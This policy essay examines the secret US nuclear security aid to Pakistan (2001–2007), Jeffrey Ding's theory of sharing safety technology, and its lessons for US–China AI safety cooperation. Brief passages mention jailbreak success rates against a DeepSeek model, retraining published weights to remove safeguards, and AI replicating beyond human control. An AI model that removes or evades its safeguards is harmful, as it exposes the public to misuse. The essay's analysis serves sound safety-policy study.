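# US nuclear security aid to Pakistan as a precedent for sharing AI safety methods

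## What reporters and officials revealed about the aid to Pakistan

Between 2001 and 2007 the United States secretly spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan protect its nuclear weapons. Washington had tried since the 1970s to keep Pakistan from getting the bomb. But after the September 11 attacks, American officials feared that terrorists or an extremist faction might get a Pakistani weapon, so they paid for fences, detectors and training. They did not share permissive action links (PALs), the locks that keep American warheads from detonating until someone enters the right code.

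Writers on artificial intelligence, including the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, cite this episode when they ask whether the United States should share AI safety methods with China. These methods are techniques, tests or procedures meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. They might protect Americans too if Chinese developers used them, but sharing them might also teach a rival something about building stronger systems. American officials had much the same worry about helping Pakistan secure its warheads.

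Sanger and Broad (2007) gave the fullest public account of the program in *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms*, a front-page New York Times article published on November 18, 2007. The article dealt mainly with nuclear security (preventing theft or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons and materials) and less with nuclear safety (preventing accidental detonations).

### How a PAL works

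The core of a PAL is a switch in the weapon's firing circuit. Sanger and Broad write that the user must enter a numeric code to start a timer for arming and detonation. Most of these switches disable themselves after a fixed number of wrong entries. In some designs, the disabled switch then sets off a small explosion inside the warhead to ruin it.

A lock like this gives little protection if a thief can wire around it, so designers bury the switch deep inside the weapon. How they do this is one of the more sensitive secrets of warhead design. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Times's Three-Year Silence on Pakistan's Nukes* (2007) acknowledges that anyone writing about it publicly has to guess at some details.

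There are also simpler kinds of lock. In *Pakistan's Nuclear Security*, a 2010 paper for the Indian defense institute IDSA, Christopher Clary reports a distinction that Ashley Tellis of the Carnegie Endowment drew. Tellis's categories A and B are essentially padlocks on the containers that hold nuclear components. From category C upward, the lock is part of the weapon's design. A state can fit a padlock without telling anyone how its bomb works, which is hardly possible with an embedded lock.

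### From the 1998 tests to the 2007 report

Officials told Sanger and Broad that Washington debated sharing security techniques with Pakistan at least twice, first after Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998. Government atomic scientists favored sharing them, but officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that the transfers would break US law and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 treaty that forbids helping states outside the five recognized nuclear powers to acquire nuclear weapons. The Clinton administration also still hoped to make Pakistan give up its weapons, and helping to guard them would have fit poorly with that goal.

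David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security wrote in October 2001 that, according to a former Energy Department official, Pakistan had asked for help with physical security before September 11.

The second debate began just before Secretary of State Colin Powell flew to Islamabad after the attacks. The United States was preparing to invade Afghanistan, and some officials expected the Taliban to look for nuclear weapons in Pakistan. Two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan that August. *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons*, a Congressional Research Service survey (Kerr and Nikitin, 2016), reports that Pakistan's leaders were unsure whether the United States would attack their nuclear sites if they refused to help against the Taliban. President Pervez Musharraf reportedly ordered the arsenal moved to at least six secret new locations.

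The Energy and State Departments designed the resulting program, borrowing heavily from the American effort of the previous decade to secure weapons and materials in Russia and other former Soviet states. The administration funded it through secret portions of the federal budget.

Parts of the secret program became public as early as February 2004, when NBC reported that the United States was spending millions to protect Pakistan's arsenal. Two years later, Steve Coll described the equipment on offer and the legal struggle over PALs in The New Yorker. By then the New York Times already knew the details. It held its article for more than three years because Bush administration officials had asked it to wait, warning that early publicity might set back the work of protecting the arsenal. In November 2007, with Musharraf's hold on power in doubt and Pakistani officials already talking about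 parts of the program, the newspaper told the White House that it was reopening the story, and the White House withdrew its request.

Columbia Journalism Review criticized the delay in publication because the main points were already public and readers missed a real dispute about law and policy. It acknowledged that publicity could have hurt Musharraf, who faced violent anti-American opposition at home.

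### What Pakistan received

Much of the money went to physical security, such as fencing and surveillance systems, and to equipment for tracking nuclear material if it left a secure area. Sanger and Broad also list helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detection equipment. A Washington Post report from the same month, excerpted by OODA Loop, adds intrusion detectors and ID systems. The program also trained Pakistani personnel in the United States and paid for a nuclear security training center in Pakistan. The center was supposed to open in 2007, but American officials said it was nowhere near complete.

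The nuclear security money was slightly less than one percent of known American aid to Pakistan since September 2001. That aid came to roughly $10 billion, most of it for fighting the Taliban and al-Qaeda.

Sources differ slightly on the total. Sanger and Broad's officials said "almost $100 million." NPR's *U.S. Helping Pakistan Guard Its Nuclear Arsenal*, which introduced an interview with Sanger, rounded this to $100 million. The policy analysts Finlay and Rojansky, writing for the Stimson Center in late 2009, put it at more than $100 million. They counted appropriated money, which can exceed what the government has spent, and included a range of work against nuclear smuggling, so the figures may well be compatible.

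The disagreement over what Pakistan accepted is more serious. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier, had worked on arms control in Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, which runs the country's arsenal. In 2009 he wrote in *Nuclear Security in Pakistan* that the division studied Powell's offer, accepted training and declined technology transfers, which it considered intrusive or a danger to secrecy. Taken literally, his account rules out most of the equipment that Sanger and Broad list.

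Other Pakistani officials did not go so far. The day after the Times article appeared, Pakistan's Foreign Office called it distorted and exaggerated. But in the same statement, reported in Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007), the Foreign Office confirmed "rudimentary training" and basic equipment for tracing nuclear material, which it said Pakistan needed at ports and other exit points. Khalid Banuri, an officer of the Strategic Plans Division, also acknowledged "some rudimentary equipment" in 2008, and Khan credits the US Energy Department with helping to set up screening at border crossings. The United States therefore certainly supplied some equipment. It is unclear how much of it reached the places where Pakistan keeps warheads and bomb-grade material, and Pakistan often would not show American officials where or how it used the equipment.

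### Why Washington withheld PALs

Sanger and Broad report three obstacles to sharing PALs, one of which was legal. A legal analysis in 2001 found that aiding Pakistan's weapons program, even with protective gear alone, would violate both international and American law. The United States nonetheless went on to supply protective gear. Columbia Journalism Review offers a likely explanation: the rules often permit equipment that has some use outside nuclear weapons and forbid equipment that has none. Fences can guard any site and radiation detectors are also useful at ports, but a PAL's only purpose is to control a nuclear weapon.

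Some officials also feared that PALs would teach Pakistan too much about American weaponry. This concern could be decisive even without legal objections. The Clinton administration refused to share PALs with China in the 1990s, partly for fear of revealing how American systems worked, even though China is one of the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognizes.

The third obstacle came from Pakistan, where officials suspected that American-made parts in their warheads might contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let Washington turn the weapons off. Khan adds that the transfer would have required Pakistan to reveal details of its own warhead design, which no country shares. He also mentions the risk that a state that trusts its locks may feel freer to deploy and disperse its weapons, which makes them easier to use. The American side of the debate rarely raises this risk.

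Both sides were reluctant, so it is hard to say which reason prevented the transfer of the locks. Pakistan would probably have turned them down even if the lawyers had approved the transfer. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought the legal objection was nonsense and wanted the technology shared with every nuclear state. Ding later attributed the outcome to the complexity of the locks and the lack of working contact between the two countries' engineers.

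### Did Americans help Pakistan build its own locks?

In *No PALs For Paks* (2007), the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis treated the Times article as definitive evidence that the United States had not shared PAL technology. NBC's reporting suggests otherwise. The network reported in a 2004 broadcast that some of the American money was helping Pakistan develop "secret authorization codes," and on November 6, 2007, its producer Robert Windrem wrote that the United States had secretly provided technology and training in 2003 so that Pakistani scientists could develop PALs.

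Windrem told Columbia Journalism Review that, according to several American and Pakistani sources, the help consisted of "table top" discussions about the mechanics and logic of the locks. He said a former senior CIA official had also confirmed the assistance to him. Sanger and Broad's account is consistent with this. They write that the United States has in the past shared ideas about such safeguards, though not technologies, but they don't make clear whether Pakistan was a recipient. Windrem considered the difference between sharing ideas and sharing technologies semantic, because he thought a country that can build a bomb can easily build a PAL once it understands the principle.

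The named Pakistani sources all deny American help with PALs. Khan says Pakistan accepted none, and Kerr and Nikitin cite former military officers who say the country developed its PALs alone. These denials deserve some weight, but not much, because any Pakistani government would have found it embarrassing to admit that Americans had advised on its warheads. Washington also had reason to keep quiet. George Bunn, a lawyer who helped draft the NPT, thought the treaty was unclear on such talks but was fairly confident that other rules prohibited them. American hardware probably did not go into Pakistani warheads. It is unresolved whether American scientists explained the idea behind PALs to Pakistani scientists, but Windrem's sources make it plausible.

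It is also uncertain what Pakistan built. Later writers concluded from a 2004 television interview with Samar Mubarakmand, a leading scientist in the weapons program, that every Pakistani warhead has a "code-lock device." Khalid Kidwai, the general who ran the Strategic Plans Division, spoke in 2006 of a "functional equivalent" of PALs, and on another occasion called PALs far simpler than the weapons and missiles Pakistan already made. Clary noticed that Banuri and a colleague later promised only that no single individual can operate a weapon. Requiring two people to act together would satisfy that without any code in the warhead. Tellis believed that Pakistan could make the padlock kind unaided but was less sure about locks embedded in the design. Clary raises the possibility that many of the technical barriers no longer apply once crews take the weapons out of storage and mount them on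 missiles or aircraft.

### Whether the aid worked

American officials mostly said the aid had worked. Two US intelligence assessments in November 2007 concluded that Pakistan's nuclear arsenal was safe under the conditions at the time. Admiral Mike Mullen, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in May 2009 that he was "very satisfied" with the progress the American investment had brought. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former intelligence chief at the Energy Department, called it "money well spent."

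The same people admitted that they could see little. Mullen told a Senate committee, also in May 2009, that Americans had limited knowledge of the arsenal, and Mowatt-Larssen said there was not much transparency about how Pakistan used the funds. Pakistan had refused American experts direct access to the half-dozen or so bunkers where it kept its weapon components. A former official who had worked on the program told Sanger and Broad that everything had taken too long and that "you are never sure what you really accomplished." Most of Sanger and Broad's sources were unnamed, and some of them worried that the arsenal was still vulnerable. That worry may have led them to talk, so their pessimism also needs some discounting.

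Pakistan was also reforming its own system in the same years, so the effect of the aid is hard to isolate. After the world learned in 2004 that the metallurgist A. Q. Khan had been selling Pakistani nuclear technology abroad, the Strategic Plans Division took over the innermost ring of security at nuclear sites from the laboratories. It introduced background checks, repeated every two years, in a complex where about 70,000 people worked. Feroz Khan does describe one sign of American influence, writing that Pakistan's new system for accounting for nuclear material grew out of modern training and was possibly modeled on the procedures of US national laboratories. If so, the training may have contributed more to nuclear security than the helicopters did.

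In peacetime, fences and material accounting probably address most of the danger. Mubarakmand said in 2013 that Pakistan stores its weapons in three or four parts at different locations, so a thief would find only components. In a crisis with India, Pakistan would assemble its weapons and move them out of guarded sites, and a lock inside the warhead would then matter much more. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, raised a similar concern in 2016, telling senators that Pakistan's short-range battlefield weapons cannot be made as secure once deployed.

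### Contact after 2007

When the Times article appeared, the Bush administration was already discussing a second phase with more equipment, helicopters and safety devices. It is unclear whether that phase went ahead. Khan wrote in 2009 that Pakistan had accepted nothing beyond the training, but Mullen's remarks of the same year imply continued American spending. In November 2009 General Tariq Majid, the chairman of Pakistan's Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, said that outside help must not be intrusive and that Pakistan would choose which help to accept (quoted in Arms Control Wonk 2009). At about that time, Finlay and Rojansky called for a much larger program on the Russian model, with joint scientific work to reduce the mistrust. The United States also reportedly offered to ship highly enriched uranium from Pakistan's civilian sector out of the country, but Kerr and Nikitin could not establish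 how Pakistan answered.

Pakistan now has a working training center, the Centre of Excellence for Nuclear Security, which teaches physical protection, material accounting and personnel reliability. In September 2018 it ran a course with the International Atomic Energy Agency for trainees from Pakistan and nine other countries, according to *International Training Course on Nuclear Security Concludes at PCENS* (2018), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Kerr and Nikitin describe the center without connecting it to the one that American money was building in 2007, so it may be a separate project.

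In the most recent contact, on May 20 and 21, 2026, American and Pakistani experts and officials met online to discuss fail-safe reviews, in which a government examines its own safeguards against unauthorized, accidental or mistaken nuclear use. It was the second such workshop. Since the first, a year earlier, the organizers have raised the talks to "Track 1.5," a diplomatic term for meetings that mix officials with outside experts. The American side described the US review of 2022–2024 and compared it with an earlier one from 1990–92. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026), participants agreed that such reviews need no treaty, negotiation or verification. Any Pakistani review would stay classified and under the control of Pakistan's leaders, and nobody proposed outside involvement. The organizers plan to meet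 again in 2027.

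## What Jeffrey Ding's comparison of four nuclear cases found

The United States has shared nuclear safety and security techniques with Britain, France, the Soviet Union and Russia, but it withheld important ones from China and Pakistan. Ding (2024) tried to explain why in *Keep your enemies safer*, an article in the European Journal of International Relations.

The refusals are puzzling because an accidental or unauthorized nuclear explosion is dangerous for everyone. In a crisis, a government might mistake another country's accident for an attack. John Morse, a former Pentagon official for European and NATO affairs, wrote in 1971 that he found it hard to understand why Washington had not pressed the subject of warhead safety with France before.

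Earlier scholars focused on the motives of the country giving the help. Its government may worry about seeming to approve of another state's bomb, about political damage, or about encouraging the recipient to take more risks with its weapons. Ding accepts that these motives matter, but thinks a government that wants to share a device must also be able to transfer it, which depends on how the device works and on whether the two countries' scientists know each other.

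Ding drew on archives and on 20 interviews. The interviews are probably most important for the later cases, where governments have released fewer documents.

### Why complex devices need trust

Ding divides protective technologies into basic and complex. Basic technologies either stand apart from the weapon, as a fence does, or are simple enough that foreign engineers can build their own version from the general idea. Complex technologies are built deep into the weapon. An environmental sensing device, for example, lets a warhead arm only after the device senses the conditions of flight to a target, so a warhead that falls off a loading truck does not arm. To install one, an engineer has to know how that weapon flies and how its firing system works.

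Written instructions are not enough for this kind of work because part of what the designers know is tacit knowledge, which nobody can write down in full and which people pass on by working together. The two countries' engineers therefore have to spend time with each other, and their conversations soon come close to secrets on both sides. The Americans might reveal how their own warheads work, and the recipients might expose weaknesses in theirs.

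Scientists who have worked together for years have a fair idea of what their colleagues can discuss and why they are asking. Ding argues that this trust lets them share tacit knowledge without revealing sensitive information. Without that trust, a transfer can fail even if both governments want it to succeed.

Ding argues that technical cooperation, meaning regular working contact between the scientists and engineers of two states, is necessary for sharing complex technologies but not basic ones. It does not guarantee sharing, because governments can still refuse even when their scientists get on well. The clearest evidence against his argument would be a case in which the United States transferred a complex device to a country whose weapons engineers it barely knew.

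Ding's table crosses the complexity of the technology with the strength of technical cooperation. The four cases fall into three of the four possible combinations:

| Case | Technology | Technical cooperation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Basic (the idea of early PALs) | Weak | Shared |
| China, 1990–99 | Complex | Weak | Withheld |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Weak | Withheld |
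| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex (monitoring systems) | Strong | Shared |

China and Pakistan also received basic protection during these years, as Ding would expect.

### The Soviet Union, China and Russia

American and Soviet weapons scientists had little working contact in the early 1960s. But early permissive action links (PALs) were fairly simple electromechanical locks, and Soviet engineers could develop their own once they had the idea. The United States could therefore give Moscow information about PALs without seeing a Soviet warhead or showing an American one.

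By the 1990s, American protective devices were much harder to separate from the warhead. The Clinton administration kept PALs from China partly because it feared they would improve Chinese warheads. Ding adds that the two countries' scientists lacked the contact that might have made a safe transfer possible.

However, Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that scientific cooperation between the two countries began after the political opening of the early 1970s and soon extended to nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil nuclear safety and security. Ding may still be right that cooperation on weapons was weak. But the classification of the Chinese case depends on how much contact would have counted as strong, which isn't obvious.

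The United States shared much more with Russia, including complex monitoring systems. American and Russian weapons scientists worked together regularly after the Soviet collapse. According to Sanger and Broad, both countries declassified warhead information to speed up the exchange of safety and security techniques.

The wider American program in Russia began with "quick fixes" such as window bars, blast-proof doors and fences, then added sensors, cameras and controls on staff access, according to *Nuclear Threat Reduction Measures for India and Pakistan* (Squassoni 2005), a report for the US Congress. The Energy Department also gave Russian guards blankets after officials found that the guards were leaving their posts to collect firewood. Americans could hardly have learned this without visiting the sites or talking to people who worked there. They saw much less in Pakistan, so they had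 little chance to notice such problems there.

This sequence fits Ding's theory quite well. The two sides got to know each other while working on simple, useful projects, and more sophisticated systems came later.

### What Pakistan and the United States wanted from each other

Washington had opposed Pakistan's weapons program for more than two decades before the 1998 tests, so the two countries' weapons engineers had little reason to work together. Ding's account of what followed draws on Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier. According to Khan, American officials wanted to know the broad design of Pakistan's weapons, while Pakistan wanted only the general concept behind the protective devices.

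The American request may have been innocent, since engineers cannot fit a lock deep inside a warhead without knowing something about the warhead. But Pakistani officers could not easily tell such a request from espionage. Sanger and Broad report that many in Pakistan's military suspected the American program's secret goal was to learn how to locate the arsenal and, if necessary, disable it.

Pakistan also had reason to worry that information about its arsenal could leak to other countries, even if it trusted the Americans' intentions. Squassoni explains that rumors of an Indian or even Israeli strike on Pakistan's nuclear weapons tended to spread there during crises. Information about the arsenal would be valuable to anyone planning such an attack. Musharraf later said of American help, "We don't allow any foreign intrusion in our facilities."

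Khan retired from the army in 2001, according to *Eating Grass*, IDSA's review of his book on the Pakistani bomb, so he may have learned about some of the talks held after September 11 from former colleagues. His account therefore needs some caution, but it agrees with what American officials told Sanger and Broad about Pakistani suspicion, and those officials had no obvious reason to invent it.

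Lewis's account is also hard to reconcile with Ding's explanation. If Pakistan wanted only the general concept, it wanted roughly what the United States had given the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Ding counts that as basic technology, so by his reasoning weak contact between engineers should not have prevented the transfer. The idea of sharing it had also been raised publicly. Lewis recalls that a friend wrote an op-ed in 1999 arguing that Pakistan's military coup showed the need to declassify basic information about PALs.

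If the Americans did explain the concept, as NBC's sources said, Pakistan received the idea but not the hardware, and the case supports Ding's theory fairly well. If they did not, something other than complexity stopped the United States from sharing the idea, and the law is an obvious candidate.

### How negative guidance worked

The United States had already advised France on warheads without giving it American designs. In the early 1970s French scientists described their own approaches, and American scientists told them only whether they were on the right track. Officials called this "negative guidance," or sometimes "20 questions." The help to France began in 1970–71, earlier than historians had thought, according to the National Security Archive's *Documents from Nixon and Ford Administrations Show U.S. Assistance* (2011).

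In a declassified White House memo, *Nuclear Cooperation with France*, Sonnenfeldt (1973) told Henry Kissinger that the Americans had agreed to provide negative guidance on the trigger for France's fusion warhead. An attached plan also allowed discussion of safety techniques and particular devices, provided the French could not infer how the United States designed its warheads. With one exception, concerning Soviet missile defenses, the Americans could share nothing classified above Confidential, the lowest of the main levels of secrecy. The plan called for an American monitor at every exchange meeting.

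Answers can still reveal more than the person answering intends. After a meeting about missile cooperation in May 1973, one American participant worried that the open-ended questions and answers could cause unintended problems. French specialists seemed to be exploring every possible improvement to their future missiles, including some that the US government considered especially sensitive.

Ding finds something similar to negative guidance in the later work with Russia, where American scientists could again comment on the other side's approach without explaining their own. This method protects the adviser's secrets and may avoid some legal prohibitions, but it requires the recipient to describe its designs, which Pakistan did not want to do. Using it with Pakistan might have eased the American lawyers' concerns but made Pakistan more suspicious.

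### Did the law or lack of trust block the transfer?

Sanger and Broad give a simpler explanation than Ding's: the Bush administration decided it could not share PALs with Pakistan "because of legal restrictions," although government atomic scientists favored sharing. This fits poorly with Ding's theory, because those scientists understood the technology best. They may have underestimated the difficulty of working with Pakistani engineers, but there is no sign that this difficulty changed the administration's mind.

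Ding's best reply is the comparison with China. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes China as a nuclear power, but the United States withheld complex devices from it as well as from Pakistan, so the treaty cannot explain both refusals. The French case also suggests that a determined administration can get around legal obstacles. And the United States did send Pakistan protective equipment, even though its own lawyers had objected to that too.

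The French precedent is weaker than it looks, though. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategic analyst, notes in WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* that France was an American ally and that the treaty acknowledged it as a nuclear power. He thinks France was probably the only country besides Britain that could have received this kind of help. He also suspects that Washington violated the spirit of US atomic energy law, and at times perhaps the letter. Officials willing to do this for France might not have done it for Pakistan.

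The Pakistani case is also hard to use to choose between the explanations, because both predict much the same result. The law and the technology each made it easier to give help that stayed away from the weapon. Squassoni concluded in 2005, without relying on a theory of tacit knowledge, that existing laws and policies made help with nuclear materials and personnel more feasible than help with the weapons themselves. The help Pakistan received was close to this.

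In a law for fiscal year 2003, Congress made it US policy to encourage Pakistan and India, and where appropriate work with them, to protect their nuclear devices from theft and unauthorized use. But the law required any assistance to be consistent with American obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it did not remove the conflict.

Another rival explanation is Pakistan's nuclear posture, meaning its plans for deploying and using its weapons. Squassoni notes that Pakistan's willingness to use nuclear weapons first, together with its weaker conventional forces, gave it strong incentives to deploy those weapons forward. American officials might have feared that better locks would encourage this. Yet many observers thought that forward deployment made help with warhead security more important. The United States also withheld the devices from China, which has pledged since 1964 not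 to use nuclear weapons first. A risky posture may have strengthened the case against helping Pakistan, but it doesn't explain the wider pattern.

Law and distrust probably both limited the cooperation. Legal advice probably settled the formal decision in Washington, as Sanger and Broad report. Distrust helps explain why neither government found a way around the legal obstacle, and it would probably have obstructed the work even if the lawyers had approved. *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* also mentions both US law and Pakistani sensitivities as limits. The evidence does not show which obstacle would have been easier to remove.

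### Weaknesses of the comparison

Ding compares only four cases, and his argument about complex technologies depends heavily on the contrast between Russia and the two countries that the United States refused. Russia differed from Pakistan in several ways besides scientific contact. As Squassoni explains, Moscow broadly agreed with Washington about the threat and had already promised to reduce its strategic arsenal. Much of the American help applied to weapons and material that Russia was taking out of service. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also recognized Russia as a nuclear power.

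Russia's experience may also have mattered. It had inherited a large, sophisticated weapons program, so American officials had less reason to fear that a protective device would teach it to build better warheads. That fear was prominent in the debates about China and Pakistan. All three cases would therefore fit a simple explanation based on what the recipient might learn, with little reference to trust.

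PALs count as basic technology in the Soviet case and complex technology in the later ones. This is reasonable, since the locks became harder to separate from the warhead and a general idea is easier to share than a working device. But the classification has to rest on those features, not on whether the United States managed to share the technology, because otherwise no case could count against the theory.

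Nobody appears to have published a detailed rebuttal of Ding's article. Hatz's review of 43 works, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), summarizes Ding's findings about complexity and trust without disputing them. Hatz does identify general problems with reasoning from nuclear history that also apply to Ding's article, including the lack of counterfactuals and possible biases in the historical record. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also concludes from the history of PALs that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. However, it refers to the Soviet Union, and according to Ding, the Americans could share the idea of early PALs with Moscow without much contact.

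Perhaps the most serious objection is that contact between scientists depends on politics. Hecker describes how American and Chinese scientists resumed cooperation after their governments improved relations. The talks with France followed a decision by President Nixon, and Sonnenfeldt wanted Nixon and Kissinger to have complete control over the pace and scope of the talks. Scientific contact may therefore be partly a sign that two governments already want to cooperate, in which case it deserves less credit for the results.

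But governments can change a policy faster than they can build trust between scientists. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes joint work between 2014 and 2020 on topics such as protection against nuclear and radiological terrorism. That work built on long-standing relationships between American and Chinese scientists. Powell made his offer to Pakistan within weeks of the September 11 attacks, and the engineers had no comparable relationships to draw on.

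## How advocates and skeptics apply the case to AI and China

In *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, an interview by Wang (2025), Ding recommended building channels between American and Chinese AI scientists now, so that their governments could draw on those contacts if much more powerful AI later created a chance to work together on safety.

This advice belongs to a broader argument for sharing AI safety methods with a rival, which has four premises:

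1. An accident anywhere harms everyone, so Americans benefit when a rival's systems are safer.
2. The United States can share protection without also sharing capability.
3. The rival will accept the help.
4. The help will work.

Whether protection can be separated from capability depends on the method. The history of the aid to Pakistan is a test of the other three premises.

### Who cites Pakistan and who cites the Soviet Union

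Harold Agnew, the former Los Alamos director, relied almost entirely on the common danger to argue for sharing permissive action links (PALs). "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this," he told Sanger and Broad in 2007, naming India, Pakistan, China and Iran. He cared most that nobody could use a weapon without authorization, whoever owned it. He did not discuss AI. Lewis finds the best arguments for sharing PALs in earlier articles by Dan Caldwell from 1987 and Gregory Giles from 1993, years before Pakistan tested a weapon.

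Others have used the lock as a model for AI. Ding cites a 2020 call for a "Permissive Action Link for AI" by Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The US National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), an advisory body Congress created, made a similar recommendation in 2021. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter summary from NSCAI's final report, urges the United States to "double down" on features such as standardized ways to keep unauthorized people from using advanced autonomous weapons. According to Ding, the full report also mentions PALs and the possibility of sharing such features. CSET's *AI War Games and the Challenge of China* notes that Matheny was a member of the commission, so the two endorsements were not independent.

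A lock of this kind would mainly protect against theft and capture. It would not stop an AI system from behaving dangerously while its rightful owner was using it, which is the problem much AI safety research tries to solve.

Karson Elmgren, writing for RAND in January 2025, treats the Soviet Union as the successful case and says that a lack of earlier engagement impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan. Like Ding, he favors starting early, but he thinks nontechnical topics are safer. His examples include risk management frameworks, agreed "red lines" for dangerous capabilities, and lessons from running a government safety institute. He thinks even meetings that only restate points of agreement might help, because each side would learn who its counterparts are.

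In the Foreign Affairs essay *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) rely on the Soviet case and do not mention Pakistan. They want the United States and China to discuss how to run safety tests while keeping specific tactics and the inner workings of their models private. Ding also cited the Soviet case when Wang asked whether trust was possible during a tariff war, answering that the two Cold War powers had found room to build trust at lower levels despite their existential struggle. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, supports limited exchanges without using any nuclear precedent.

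In this debate, the Soviet Union is the encouraging example and Pakistan is mostly a warning about what happens without prior contact. Writers on AI pay little attention to the fences, detectors and training, although Pakistan did accept this American aid despite its suspicion.

### Does an accident anywhere harm everyone?

Both governments accepted this premise in Pakistan's case. John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, told Sanger and Broad he was confident that the Pakistanis were serious about securing their nuclear material and that someone in the country was very intent on getting it. Pakistan's Foreign Office said in a statement published by Dawn that good nuclear security was in everyone's interest. Still, the Americans did not share their locks, and the Pakistanis kept their sites hidden. The common danger was enough to start and fund a program, but not to overcome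 either side's fear of giving away secrets.

American and Chinese experts now talk about AI in similar terms. Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, told an audience at the US Capitol in April 2026 that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe," according to The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026). Knight and Singer point out that someone could use a model from either country to design a pathogen or attack a power grid anywhere. Chinese developers also publish the weights (the numbers needed to run a model) for most of their models, so people in other countries can download them. Weak safeguards in a Chinese model are therefore partly a problem for the United States.

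The premise is less convincing for other failures. Wang suggested to Ding that an AI malfunction might be less visible than a nuclear explosion. Ding replied with the example of an autonomous military drone that enters contested waters by accident or because someone has hacked it. Both countries would want to avoid that. But if a Chinese hospital's diagnostic software makes mistakes, nearly all the victims will be in China. Helping to prevent those mistakes may still be worthwhile, but the argument from American self-interest mostly covers pathogens, cyberattacks, military accidents and systems that escape human control.

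### Will the rival accept the help?

Pakistan accepted help that it could use without Americans watching, but little that came closer to its weapons. Pakistan's Foreign Office described the cooperation as training and "ideas," with "red lines" that kept its own controls secure.

Pakistani suspicion had some basis. A week before the Times article, AFP's *US has secret plans to safeguard Pakistan's nukes* (2007) relayed a Washington Post report that the United States had contingency plans to secure Pakistan's weapons if they risked falling into the wrong hands. American officials worried that they did not know where all the weapons were. Information that would have helped them check on their aid would also have helped them carry out such a plan, so Pakistan had good reason to withhold it even if every American in the program was sincere.

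Some Chinese observers have similar fears about AI. *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* reports worries that sharing safety data is a ruse to obtain China's technical secrets and that American labs use safety concerns to control how the technology develops. Tong Zhao, a Carnegie Endowment expert on nuclear arms control negotiations, says Chinese strategists are generally skeptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. The article adds that the "unequal treaties" China signed in the 19th century have made officials wary of deals that might lock the country into second place.

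These fears resemble Pakistani suspicions of a kill switch, but they are harder to dispel. Engineers can search a component for a hidden switch, and published code is even easier to inspect. Some of China's biggest labs, including Baidu, have adopted open-source code from Anthropic's developers that governs how AI agents communicate, so Chinese companies evidently do not refuse American software on principle. But no inspection can show that safety work won't slow China down, because testing takes time and computing power no matter who designed the tests.

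The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer parallel to this fear. In it, the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under an international organization. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Chinese officials could see an AI safety agreement the same way, especially if it locked in the current ranking of the two countries.

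Sheehan thinks safety exchanges can work without trust, because each country would adopt a method only if it thought doing so served its own security. Pakistan's behavior partly supports him. According to Sanger and Broad, the discovery of A. Q. Khan's smuggling network convinced Pakistan that it needed better protection. That reason to improve security didn't depend on what Pakistan thought of Washington's motives.

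It is unclear whether China's leaders have reached that point with AI. Knight and Singer describe a safety framework that Chinese authorities published in September 2025, which covers AI help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and AI that replicates itself beyond human control. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, suggests that China's stated concerns are performative and meant "to make the Americans look bad." Ding told The Economist that real momentum tends to come only after a tragic accident, and mentioned the Bhopal chemical disaster of 1984 and the Chernobyl meltdown of 1986. The aid to Pakistan fits this pattern, since it took the September 11 attacks to prompt it.

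### Will the help work?

The evidence from Pakistan is encouraging but thin. *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* credits substantial American assistance with making the arsenal "largely safe and secure during peacetime." The Stimson Center called the Bush administration's program only a first step and warned that opportunities for theft were growing. Both judgments may be correct, because guards and accounting can improve while the number of weapons and the amount of material to guard keep rising.

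In AI, outsiders could check some of the results. Knight and Singer cite US government research on R1-0528, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The research found that standard jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safety controls) produced harmful responses 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for similar American models. If Chinese developers adopted a shared safeguard, Americans could run the same tests on the next model to see whether the rate fell, a kind of measure they never had in Pakistan.

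But these tests do not cover systems that a Chinese company or the Chinese military keeps private, and those systems may be the most dangerous. A published model is also harder to protect than a warhead in a bunker, because a user who downloads its weights can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

The recipient also has to want to use the help. The Economist describes Chinese labs as comparatively lax about safety and suggests this may be because their models are not yet powerful enough to pose existential threats, or because the labs lack the time and money for testing. Sharing ready-made tests would help if the problem is time and money, but would achieve little if the labs see no need for them.

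At least some Chinese institutions have the skills to use the safety methods they receive. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institution, evaluated 18 large language models in seven areas of serious risk and found biological and chemical risks in most of the models.

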